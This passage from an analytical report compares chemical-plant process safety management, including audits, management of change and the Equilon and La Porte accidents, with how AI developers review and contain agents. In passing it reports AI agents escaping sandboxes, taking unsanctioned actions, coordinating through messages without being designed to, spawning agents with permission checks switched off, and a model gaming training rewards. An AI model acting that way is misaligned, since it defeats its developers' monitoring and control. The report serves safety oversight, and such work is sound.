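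The other 16 files are signed, but the same manager might have approved them all in one afternoon without reading them. An approval dated after startup is also a failure, and an auditor who only counts blank spaces would miss it. Even if all 20 files had been complete, others at the plant might not have been. If one file in ten lacks an authorization, a sample of 20 contains none of those files about 12% of the time.

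Sampling the change log cannot reveal changes that nobody logged. To look for those, the auditor has to start with evidence of a change, such as a new valve, a maintenance order or a revised control program, and ask for the change file. This check may be the most valuable part of the audit, because people who skip the procedure entirely probably skip the hazard review too.

### Counterparts at an AI developer

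The pairings below are analogies based on the purpose of each OSHA element. They are not requirements that any developer has to meet.

| OSHA element | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | Staff who work with agents help analyze the risks and can read the results | Close |
| Process safety information | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | **No good counterpart** |
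| Process hazard analysis | Analysis of how agents could escape or cause harm, updated for new models | Partial |
| Operating procedures | Written limits for agent runs, and a named person who can stop them | Close |
| Training | Practice for on-call staff in judging alerts and stopping runs | Close |
| Contractors | Checks on outside evaluators and the test environments they build | Close |
| Pre-startup safety review | Check of isolation, monitors and shutdown tools before a run or restart | Close |
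| Mechanical integrity | Regular tests of sandboxes, monitors and shutdown tools | Partial |
| Hot work permit | Dated permission for a single test with safeguards switched off | Partial |
| Management of change | Review before staff change a model, permission, monitor or sandbox | Partial |
| Incident investigation | Prompt investigation of escapes and near misses | Close |
| Emergency planning and response | Plan for isolating agents, revoking credentials and warning outsiders | Partial |
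| Compliance audits | Review of whether the company keeps its own safety commitments | Partial |
| Trade secrets | Investigators' access to confidential records by agreement | **No good counterpart** |

Process safety information has no good counterpart for AI models, which matters because several other elements depend on it. Under the OSHA standard, a plant has to compile this information before it analyzes hazards. Inspectors use its limits to decide when equipment is deficient, and a plant can skip the change procedure only for a "replacement in kind", which means a part that meets the design specification. Chemists can measure the temperature at which a substance decomposes, but nobody has a comparable specification for what a model will do with a new tool or an impossible task. A developer therefore has no sound basis for treating one model as a replacement in kind for another.

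Process safety auditing applies better to an agent's sandbox than to the agent itself. A developer can specify which machines the agent may reach from the sandbox, and staff can test whether it can reach any others. But the test results can become outdated even if nobody changes the sandbox. Corrosion usually thins a tank wall gradually, so an inspector can estimate how long the wall will last. A sandbox might hold for a year and then fail on the day a more capable model is run in it.

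The trade secrets element has no good counterpart for a different reason. OSHA requires the employer to give auditors the information they need, but METR's access at Anthropic depends on the company's consent, and another developer could refuse.

Software teams commonly keep an automatic history of changes to their code and configuration, so an auditor could compare every entry with the approvals instead of walking around looking for new pipes, as in a plant. The auditor couldn't rely on this history if the agents under audit could alter it.

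### Audit cycles and outside auditors

OSHA requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance. At least one person who knows the process must take part in the evaluation, and the employer must document a response to every finding and keep the two most recent reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required audits every three years under its parallel Risk Management Program since 1996. Under both sets of rules, a company has generally been able to audit itself.

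EPA has changed its mind several times about whether to require third-party audits after an accident. It adopted a requirement in 2017, with a compliance date no earlier than 2021, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. It repealed the requirement in 2019. In 2024 it brought third-party audits back as part of a wider rule, and in March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering that rule, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

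The 2024 version requires an outside auditor after a single accidental release that meets EPA's criteria for seriousness. A regulator may also require one where conditions at the plant could lead to a release. eCFR's *Third-party audits* sets out the terms. The auditor must have experience with the type of plant, may not profit from the outcome beyond the fee, and may not take a job with the company for two years after the report. The audit team can include the plant's own staff if an independent auditor leads it. The auditor must summarize significant changes between the draft and final reports, which makes it harder for a company to get findings removed unnoticed. The company has 90 days to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response under penalty of law, and the board's audit committee must receive a copy.

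An outside audit can come years after an accident. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, repeats an EPA example in which a plant audits itself in August 2024 and has a reportable accident that October. An outside auditor replaces the company's own team only at the next scheduled audit, due by August 2027, almost three years after the accident.

In February 2026, EPA proposed either repealing the third-party requirement or limiting it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years. The second option would also drop the two-year employment ban and the copy to the board, and would end the requirement after ten years unless the evidence supported keeping it. Under either option, EPA would still require outside audits in some enforcement settlements.

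EPA's main argument against requiring outside audits, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), is that it has no quantitative data showing that compliance improves when they replace self-audits. It also worries that there are too few qualified auditors, and that a bad audit could divert a plant's resources from real hazards. It notes that of 801 facilities with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 had no other within ten years. But the remaining 279, more than a third, did have another, which seems a high enough rate to justify an outside audit after the first. EPA is also partly responsible for the shortage of data, since it repealed the 2017 requirement before any plant had to comply. The agency still believes some facilities audit themselves inadequately, and it reports a clear direct benefit from the outside audits it has required in settlements.

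The proposal drew about 31,000 comments and was still under review on August 7, 2026, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) expected a final rule late that year. Unless a final rule changes the 2024 requirement, plants must comply with it from May 10, 2027, according to eCFR's *Applicability*.

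## Which organizational elements predict a release

An auditor who finds several weak elements at a plant needs to know which make a release more likely. Neither the OSHA list nor the CCPS list ranks its elements by how well they predict a release. Researchers have struggled to produce such a ranking because major releases are rare and few studies have measured management quality at plants that had no major release.

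### Counts from accident investigations

Much of the evidence comes from researchers reading accident investigations and ranking the contributing factors by how often they appear. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) ranks the factors in 79 incidents at US chemical manufacturers, using US Chemical Safety Board reports and companies' internal investigations. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, sponsored the work. Across all 79 incidents, operating procedures were the most common factor, followed by mechanical integrity and design. Among the most severe incidents, the top five were safeguards, design, safety culture, preventive maintenance and emergency response. Management of change was not in the top five at any level of severity.

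Wang and colleagues compare their results with two earlier counts of CSB investigations, one of 60 cases by Fyffe and colleagues and one of 64 by Baybutt. Both had design, operating procedures and preventive maintenance near the top. All three counts drew on CSB reports and probably share many accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. Other counts differ. Primatech lists abnormal and non-routine work among the top issues in 68 CSB incidents, and safety culture ranked first in a count of 81 incidents across 14 industries.

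Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers classify what they read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that safety culture arguably contributes to every accident, but in most cases they count it as a factor only where there was a clear deficiency. Their overall ranking gives design six points and safety culture three, but the points depend on how often a factor reached the top five in three overlapping groups of incidents, so design did not necessarily contribute to twice as many accidents.

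### The missing comparison

A bigger problem is that accident collections leave out plants that had no accidents. Suppose 80% of plants with accidents have weak management of change, which would put it near the top of any count. If 70% of all other plants have the same weakness, the odds of finding it are 80 to 20, or 4, at a plant with an accident and 70 to 30, or about 2.3, at any other plant. The odds ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second, is only about 1.7, where 1 would mean no association.

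Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants have an accident. Management of change is weak at 710 of the plants, and 80 of those (11%) have an accident, compared with 20 (7%) of the other 290. Finding this weakness should therefore raise an auditor's estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 11%. A rarer weakness could be much more informative. If 20% of plants with accidents had it and only 5% of the others did, it would rank low in a count, but 31% of the plants with it would have an accident.

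Investigators also look harder for management failures after an accident. According to European Union guidance quoted in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006), management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported major accidents. Nobody can tell whether 85% is unusually high without an equally thorough search at plants that had no accident.

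Wang and colleagues analyzed 23,837 OSHA citations, 849 of them from inspections involving deaths. Within the process safety standard, four of the five most cited elements were the same in the fatal cases as in all cases: mechanical integrity, process safety information, hazard analysis and operating procedures. The fifth was management of change overall and training in the fatal cases. OSHA does not inspect plants at random, so this isn't a fair test of prediction, but it suggests that some elements appear often in accident reports simply because plants often get them wrong.

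The evidence from the containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI has the same limitation. Other organizations with no known escape may also restart evaluations without a proper review or fail to check a test machine's internet connection.

### Accident rates at US plants

A better design compares plants that had accidents with plants that did not. EPA's Risk Management Program makes this possible because covered plants must file a five-year accident history. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* describes the first set of data, from more than 15,000 facilities. Later studies, such as *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, used the data to examine how accident frequency and severity varied with a plant's size, the hazardousness of its chemicals and processes, and the regulatory programs that covered it. These characteristics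 help explain where accidents happen, but they don't measure how well a plant reviews changes or trains its operators.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues came closer to testing management in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (2007). To find out whether plants that prevent everyday injuries also prevent major accidents, they matched accident histories with OSHA injury records for 1996 to 2000 at 1,086 plants. The 53 plants that had an accident with a death, an evacuation, major property damage or a similar consequence reported injury rates 24% lower than the others.

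The type of plant accounts for this result. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants tend to have few injuries but larger chemical hazards. To adjust for this, the researchers gave each plant a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by the quantity at which EPA's rule applies, took the base-2 logarithm and added up the results. A plant with a single chemical at four times the threshold scores 2.

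After this adjustment, they found no statistically significant association, at the usual 0.05 cutoff, between injury rates and either major accidents (p = 0.09) or accidents that injured someone (p = 0.14). With so few accidents in the sample, they could have missed a moderate effect, and there was a hint of higher risk at plants with very high injury rates. But they found no sign that plants with low injury rates had a low risk of major accidents.

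Some evidence suggests that accidents became less frequent under the regulations as a whole. EPA's *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* describes a decline in accidents over a decade at about 10,000 continuously covered facilities, even though hazard levels at covered facilities rose. The decline doesn't show which element helped, and something other than the rule could have caused it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that OSHA had projected that its own standard would cut the risk by 80% in years six to ten, but that data for 1995 to 1999 showed no significant trend in accidents.

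According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the 15,430 plants covered by EPA's rule reported 1,970 accidents in five years, or about one per plant every 40 years. Because accidents were so rare, the researchers concluded in 2006 that conventional statistics could not robustly validate any survey or audit as a predictor of them. They proposed selecting 100 plants that had an accident and 100 similar plants that had not, giving both groups the same survey, and following them for another five years. The follow-up is important because people who have just been through an accident may judge their managers more harshly than they would have before it.

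AI evaluations produce many more observations than chemical plants do. AISI, for example, could compare its 10 runs with unsanctioned actions against the 112 without. But all 122 runs took place under the same management, so the comparison might show which tasks or settings are risky but not which organizational element is weak. Finding the weak element would require comparable records from many organizations, and there are few frontier developers.

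### Staff surveys and offshore leaks

Surveys of employees can predict ordinary injuries quite well. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a company safety director and a consultant who compared survey scores with three years of injury rates at 12 facilities and found a correlation of −0.87, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Predicting releases has proved harder. A study of six European chemical sites found no robust correlation between release rates and its survey and audit scores, though its investigators judged the release data to be poor.

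The results of a study of 13 offshore oil and gas companies changed from one year to the next. In the first year, companies with better health and safety auditing scores had fewer dangerous occurrences, which is one of the few statistical results for a specific management element. In the second year, that association did not reappear, and the association between management commitment and dangerous occurrences was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

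The best statistical evidence comes from studies of hydrocarbon leaks on Norwegian offshore installations. These leaks can start a major fire or explosion, and they happen more often than those disasters do. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik et al., 2011) used a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company to measure safety climate, which is roughly how much priority people think their workplace gives to safety. Across 28 installations, those with worse scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

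Installations with worse climate scores had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Leaks may lower people's opinion of safety, or old equipment may cause both leaks and low morale. An assessor could still use the scores as a warning, but they don't establish that improving the climate would prevent leaks. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 2,188 people suggests, because the comparison covers only 28 installations.

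Norwegian researchers have studied work practices mainly by examining hydrocarbon leaks that occurred. *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010* (Vinnem and Røed, 2012) reports an average of 14 leaks a year in process areas on the Norwegian shelf between 2008 and 2011, and analyzes causes using companies' investigation reports. Such reports can show what workers were doing when a leak began, but measuring how much a particular practice raises the risk would also require records of the same work done without a leak.

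### Leading indicators

The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, published Recommended Practice 754 to make process safety easier to measure. The document followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that oil and chemical companies typically relied on injury trends, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

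The practice arranges indicators in a four-tier pyramid. Tier 1 covers major releases and Tier 2 less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that has to open, and Tier 4 covers lapses in operating discipline. The reasoning, according to AIChE's *Predict Incidents* (2016), is that minor events happen before serious ones, so an increase in minor events might mean that a serious one is imminent. ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* reported that the CSB's recommendations director called leading indicators "likely predictors" of serious failures.

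This is plausible, but it is an argument about how accidents develop, not a measured success rate. The design of the indicators also makes it hard to test. According to API, the practice standardizes the definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 but leaves each company to define its own indicators in Tiers 3 and 4. Statistical validity requires a consistent definition and a minimum amount of data, according to the guiding principles reproduced in GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards. A researcher can't easily pool Tier 4 results from 50 companies if each has counted something different.

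A rise in minor reports is also ambiguous, since it may mean that more is going wrong or that people have become more willing to report. An AI developer that counted its agents' blocked actions would have the same problem, because a higher count could come from more dangerous agents, greater use or a better monitor.

### Good scores before two accidents

Esso had a strong reputation before an explosion at its gas plant in Longford, Australia, on September 25, 1998. An engineer who worked on the official inquiry wrote in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) that Esso's process safety practices were well ahead of those at most other hazardous Australian sites. Esso also had an enviable record on lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work.

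That morning, pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, and staff could not restart them. Cold liquid continued to flow, and part of the plant that normally ran at about 100 °C fell to about −48 °C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. The operators saw the loss of warm oil as a production problem and did not know it was dangerous. Shortly after noon, staff restarted the flow of oil. Hot oil entered a heat exchanger that was still very cold, and the exchanger broke open. The explosion killed two people and injured eight.

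The Royal Commission inquiry found that Esso had an extensive safety management system but inadequate training and procedures for this hazard. Isolating one part of the oil circuit would have prevented the accident. Earlier operating instructions had required this step without giving the reason, and Esso dropped the step when it standardized its procedures. Exxon, Esso's parent company, concluded in its own report that a hazard and operability study might have identified the danger, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

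Esso's injury record measured only personal safety. Its reputation for process safety was more relevant, but its extensive safety system did not ensure that the people on shift understood what would happen if the pumps stopped.

In 2012, a survey of employees at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, rated their perception of safety as "World Class", the top category. On November 15, 2014, the plant released about 24,000 pounds of highly toxic methyl mercaptan, and four workers died.

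DuPont's safety survey had 24 multiple-choice questions about leadership, structure, and processes and actions, according to CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). DuPont had found that better scores went with lower injury rates, which gave it some statistical support for using the survey to predict injuries, but not releases. The questions covered only personal safety. DuPont's consulting business had written 13 questions about process safety after the Texas City refinery explosion, but the La Porte plant did not use them.

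Employees' written comments in the same 2012 survey were more informative than the score and gave good reason to doubt it. One employee wrote that because of the effort spent on documentation, "our processes may actually be less safe than they were before". Four months before the release, a supervisor said in an interview, "We just have to make it look good," referring to the effort to reduce incident numbers.

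An outside audit in 2007 had a different fault. The auditors counted the plant's methyl mercaptan detectors as conforming because they existed, without checking whether they could protect anyone. The alarms were set at 25 parts per million, although OSHA's ceiling limit was 10, and the building had no lights or sirens to warn the people inside.

The equivalent mistake at an AI developer would be to treat a good record on ordinary computer security, such as few stolen passwords and prompt software updates, as evidence that the company can contain its agents. That record doesn't measure containment, even if some of the same people work on both.

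### What case findings add

Investigators who study a single accident can trace how a weakness led to the release, which a correlation doesn't show. The CSB's account of the La Porte release begins with the flawed design of an incinerator that the plant installed in 2011. Liquid collected in the vent pipes leading to it. The plant did not fully solve this problem through hazard analysis or management of change, and instead gave operators daily instructions to drain the liquid inside the building. On the night of the release, workers did not realize that they had cleared a blockage elsewhere and that methyl mercaptan was flowing into the vent pipes. They opened the drains to clear what they thought was the usual liquid buildup.

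Managers who read this account know what to change. If they knew only that a poor safety climate goes with more leaks, they could spend a year on posters and speeches without fixing the causes.

A careful investigation can also show that a weakness mattered less than it seemed. Neither of the building's two rooftop fans was working that night, despite an "urgent" repair order written nearly a month earlier. But the CSB concluded that working fans probably would not have prevented a lethal atmosphere, because the release was so large. A simple count of maintenance failures would give the broken fans the same weight as any other failure.

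Case findings are more convincing when investigators find the same kind of weakness in different accidents. The CSB found poor management of change at La Porte, at Equilon's refinery in Anacortes, and at the Williams plant in Geismar. CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* (2018) calls inadequate maintenance a recurring root cause. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB issues new incident reports*, the CSB also found gaps in the work permits at a PEMEX refinery where contract workers opened the wrong flange and released hydrogen sulfide. These cases establish that a weakness can lead to a release, but not how often it does.

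Assessors of AI developers will probably have to rely on individual cases for some time, because there are too few companies and known escapes for useful statistics. OpenAI's restart on July 7 is good evidence that resuming work without understanding an earlier failure can lead to another. It doesn't show how likely that is, and assessors have no statistical basis for giving one element twice the weight of another in an overall score.

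The table below grades the evidence for each element, which is separate from how important the element may be.

| Support | Element | Evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistics** | Process safety culture, measured as safety climate | Kongsvik and colleagues linked it to leaks on 28 installations; the direction of cause is unclear |
| **Repeated case findings** | Design and hazard analysis | Longford, La Porte and accident counts |
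| | Mechanical integrity | Accident counts and the CSB's maintenance findings; also a common violation in OSHA inspections generally |
| | Operating procedures and training | Longford, La Porte and accident counts |
| | Management of change | La Porte, Equilon and Williams Geismar; absent from the top fives of Wang and colleagues |
| | Work permits | PEMEX and La Porte |
| | Audits and corrective action | La Porte; one offshore association that did not recur the next year |
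| | Emergency response | Accident counts and La Porte; mainly affects the harm after a release, not its likelihood |
| **Argument only** | Leading indicators in Tiers 3 and 4 | Minor failures should precede major ones; companies define the indicators differently |
| | Employee participation | Surveys link it to fewer injuries, not to fewer releases |
| | Access to trade secrets | Auditors and investigators need the information to do their work |

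## Management of change

Management of change (MOC) and the pre-startup safety review that follows it apply to more than construction work, such as installing a new reactor or a different pump. In the first accident that the CSB describes in its 2001 bulletin on the subject, nobody had built or replaced anything. A storm had interrupted the process, and staff had to deal with a vessel in a state that none of their written procedures covered.

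### The Equilon refinery fire

The Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had a unit that turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products such as gasoline. The process leaves behind a solid residue, coke, in steel drums several stories high. Operators normally fill one drum with hot oil, switch the flow to an empty one, and cool the full drum with steam and then water. The steam opens passages through the tarry mass so the water can reach the inside. The operators then open the drum at the top and bottom and cut out the coke.

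On November 24, 1998, a storm cut the refinery's power about an hour after operators began filling a drum, which was then roughly 7% full. Power returned after two hours, but restoring the steam supply took another ten. By then the oil in the pipe leading to the drum had started to solidify, and operators could not inject steam by the normal route.

The refinery had faced a similar problem in 1996. Staff put water into a partly filled drum, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal investigation team recommended that the refinery write procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums, but nobody finished writing them.

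In 1998 the process supervisor, remembering the 1996 incident, told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he met the operators, with no engineer present, to decide how to empty it. The drum's bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on its outer surface read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was wary because of the earlier incident. The group decided that the drum was not very hot inside and would be safe to open if they injected some steam first. They connected a steam hose, but probably only a little steam got through.

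The group expected tar to drain out, so they kept as few people nearby as possible and had the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus in case toxic compounds remained. These precautions addressed the wrong hazard. The sensors measured the temperature of the material next to the wall, but the core was still hot enough to break down the oil and had formed a pocket of hot, pressurized, volatile liquid. When the operator lowered the bottom of the drum, hot vapor escaped and burst into flames. The supervisor, an operator and four contract workers died.

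A heat transfer calculation would have indicated that the drum needed weeks to cool, but the group opened it about 37 hours after the power failed. An engineer at the meeting might have done the calculation, or at least questioned what the sensors were measuring. The CSB noted that this was not an emergency and that the staff had time to investigate more thoroughly. It concluded that the refinery could have avoided the fire if a team experienced in hands-on operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations had managed the "change". It advised companies to apply management of change to abnormal situations, altered procedures and departures from standard operating conditions, as well as to new equipment.

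### Steps of the procedure

The procedure works only if someone on shift first recognizes a change. The CSB advises plants to define safe limits for each process and train staff to notice when conditions move outside them. Equilon, for example, could have required a review before anyone opened a drum that had stopped filling early.

Staff must then decide whether the change is exempt. OSHA and EPA both exempt replacements in kind. A new gasket of the same material and rating would normally qualify, but one of the same size in a different material might not. Without this exemption, a plant would have to review every routine repair. The exemption also makes it easy to avoid a review, particularly if the person classifying the job is under pressure to finish it.

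For any other change, people from several disciplines look for hazards. The second accident in the CSB's bulletin shows why asking an expert isn't enough. In October 1998, sludge blocked a reactor at the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore, about three months after the plant had changed how it made its catalyst. A chemist found that a sample of the sludge reacted with water, releasing heat and gas. The chemist and an engineer still recommended water, because they thought a large amount added quickly would absorb the heat. But the reactor held far more material than the small laboratory sample and was much more enclosed, so gas couldn't escape as freely. The two experts were trying to clear the blockage, and nobody had the separate job of asking how their plan could go wrong.

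Next, someone has to approve the change. A shift supervisor can approve a small one, but the CSB recommends that riskier changes go to someone more senior. It found that an approval step at CONDEA Vista would have sent the plan to a technical manager, who might have spotted its flaws.

The people who will carry out the approved plan then need to receive it in writing. After the water was added at CONDEA Vista, the day shift supervisor and the process supervisor agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The day shift supervisor left a one-line instruction to use steam, and the night shift applied it continuously. Within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing an estimated $13 million in damage.

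The pre-startup safety review comes last. OSHA's standard requires staff to confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, operators are trained, and the change has been through MOC. This is a separate step because the hazard review examines a plan, and what people install may differ from it.

A temporary change also needs an expiry date. CCPS guidance, which the CSB quotes, requires anyone who wants to depart from normal practice to state the reason, the control measures and the duration. When that period ends, staff should restore the original arrangement or apply again. Otherwise a hose fitted for a weekend can stay in place for years without ever being reviewed as a permanent part of the plant.

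### Late and incomplete reviews at Williams Geismar

A plant can have all these steps and carry them out badly. On June 13, 2013, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The explosion killed two workers, and 167 other people reported injuries. The CSB traced the accident to weaknesses in the plant's safety management over the previous 12 years, according to ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire* (2016).

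Williams had installed valves that could cut the heat exchanger off from its pressure relief device, and it relied on staff to keep the right valves open. On the day of the accident, the exchanger was out of service and isolated from the relief device. Staff introduced heat during non-routine work, the liquid propane mixture inside warmed, and the rising pressure could not be relieved.

The company did review the new valves, but late, and it missed the danger of overpressure. Its pre-startup review was incomplete. It also failed to complete an important hazard analysis recommendation meant to protect the exchanger. Like Equilon, it had no procedure for the work its staff were doing that day.

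Late reviews are a particular problem because rejecting the change has become expensive by then. If a reviewer objects to a valve before it is installed, the company has to revise the design. Once the plant depends on the valve, the same objection may mean a shutdown, so the reviewer has a strong incentive to find the valve acceptable.

### What counts as a change at an AI developer

The CSB's broad definition suits AI developers because many important changes to their agents involve no construction and little visible work. At least five kinds need a review:

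- **A new model behind an existing agent.** The agent keeps its name, permissions and users, but the tests that justified those permissions were tests of the old model.
- **A new tool or wider access.** An agent that can suddenly send email or reach another computing cluster can make mistakes that the earlier review had no reason to consider.
- **A changed monitor threshold.** Suppose a monitor scores actions from 0 to 100 and alerts staff above 70. Raising the limit to 80 takes one edit to a settings file, and from then on nobody receives alerts for scores between 70 and 80.
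- **A new evaluation environment.** Isolation tests on the previous environment reveal nothing about the connections in this one.
- **A restart after an incident.** The incident has shown that at least one assumption behind the earlier approval was wrong, as it had when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7.

Some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding to make them. OpenAI had planned for separate agents, but in May its agents began leaving messages for one another and became a cooperating group. This was an abnormal situation like the one at Equilon, and under the CSB's advice it would have warranted a review.

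Old settings can weaken control over agents as the agents improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), legacy instructions that nobody had revisited led an agent to start others with their permission checks switched off in one of that year's incidents at Anthropic. Reviewers should therefore examine both a new model and the instructions it will inherit.

### Replacing the model behind a coding agent

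Suppose 500 engineers at an AI developer use an internal coding agent. The agent can edit code and launch jobs on a test cluster, and a person has to approve anything that goes into production. The team that maintains the agent wants to switch to a newer, more capable model. The table shows how the procedure could work in this case.

| Step | Question | Who answers or approves |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is anyone about to run the agent on a model that is not on its approved list? | An automatic check that blocks the switch and opens a change file |
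| Like-for-like test | Is this exactly the same model on equivalent hardware? | A reviewer outside the team; here the answer is no |
| Hazard review | What could this model do with the agent's current access that the old one could not? Can the monitors still follow it? | The agent's owner, a security engineer, a researcher who studies model behavior and an on-call responder |
| Authorization | Is the remaining risk acceptable, for which users and for how long? | A senior manager who is not responsible for the team's deadlines |
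| Written instructions | What may the agent do, and when should the person on call stop it without asking? | The agent's owner writes them, and on-call staff confirm that they understand them |
| Pre-startup review | With this model running, does the sandbox hold, does a test alert reach a person, and does the stop control work? | The security engineer, after trying each one |
| Expiry | Has the pilot shown enough to justify wider use? | The same senior manager; approval lapses after 30 days without a new decision |

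The manager might approve a pilot with 20 engineers and no access to the test cluster. The more tasks the agent does, the more likely the pilot is to reveal a problem. If the new model does something seriously wrong once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of seeing no problem is about 61% after 500 tasks and about 5% after 3,000. So the manager should set a number of tasks as well as a number of days, and should not expect a pilot without the wider access to reveal behavior that appears only with it.

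Before the pilot begins, the change file should also state when staff must return to the old model. For example, on-call staff could have standing orders to switch back after a single confirmed attempt to act outside the sandbox or interfere with a monitor. Agreeing on this early is better because within two weeks the engineers may depend on the new model, and someone will probably argue that a single attempt was a fluke.

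Returning to the old model stops the new one from doing more, but the code the new model has already written stays in place. The developer therefore has to label that code from the first day, so that people can find it and remove it if necessary, and has to keep the old model available. Anthropic made a similar reversal in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the behavior appeared.

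### Checks before a model's first internal use

AI developers often start using a model internally well before they release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company first used Claude Opus 4.6 internally, as it had with its other frontier models. A review timed to the public release would therefore come too late to protect the company's own systems.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) lists the evidence behind its assessment of Mythos Preview, including an audit of the model's behavior, pilot use inside the company, monitoring of the training data, and experience with earlier models. The last is close to a like-for-like argument, in which the good record of previous models is a reason to trust a similar new one. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than its previous releases and gave this argument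 less weight than before. Although Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent, Anthropic did not give it permission to manage access controls.

By August, Anthropic was describing a formal review before internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, went through this review, and the company first used it in a limited way in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence at this stage comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved earlier in training. This is like a plant approving a reactor based on tests of a prototype. It can be reasonable if the two are similar enough, but the review has to establish that similarity.

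Mowshowitz welcomed the review but suggested that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which may be the most dangerous stage. This seems right for an agent with access to code and computing clusters. The limited rollout partly addresses this concern, provided that someone has to make a new decision before expanding it.

Model 2 also shows how hard it can be to match the review to the size of the change. It scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. Mowshowitz equates that gap to roughly a month of progress, and The Next Web noted that the margin of error was wide. But on a test of diagnosing past technical problems at Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reviewer who looked only at the index might have treated Model 2 as a minor update. The diagnosis test is probably more relevant for an internal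 agent, since it measures the kind of work the agent will do.

Practice at other companies varies. For its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal use. One said after, another said before, and a third said only some took place before. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that whenever a developer begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a risk report that includes an argument for why the model is safe to deploy.

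Anthropic's checks for evaluations became more specific after the incidents of July 2026. It now asks outside testers to verify an environment's isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. These checks are very close to a pre-startup safety review. They also address a problem that a plant doesn't have, by testing the sandbox with the same model it will have to contain.

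### The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests and answers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers lacked them until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August report. The case concerns misuse by people rather than loss of control of an agent, but it shows how a company can install a safeguard and fail to notice for 11 months that it isn't working on part of the system.

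The cause was a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Reviewers therefore had no list of flagged exchanges that might have alerted them by being unusually empty. Similarly, the relief device at Geismar may have been in good order, but closed valves had cut it off from the equipment it was supposed to protect.

A pre-startup check could have found the gap in May 2025. Staff would have needed to list every route to the models, not just the public product, and send a harmless test request through each one to see whether the classifier blocked it and recorded the attempt. Anthropic's February 2026 report listed the classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback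 platforms in that report and raised its rating for February to low.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models to search everything that people had typed during the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the consequences, though it depends on how well that model detected dangerous conversations. Anthropic took the discovery as a sign that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

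That summer the company found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, Mowshowitz reports. Here too, nobody had tested the safeguard as deployed.

### Reviews at a company that changes every day

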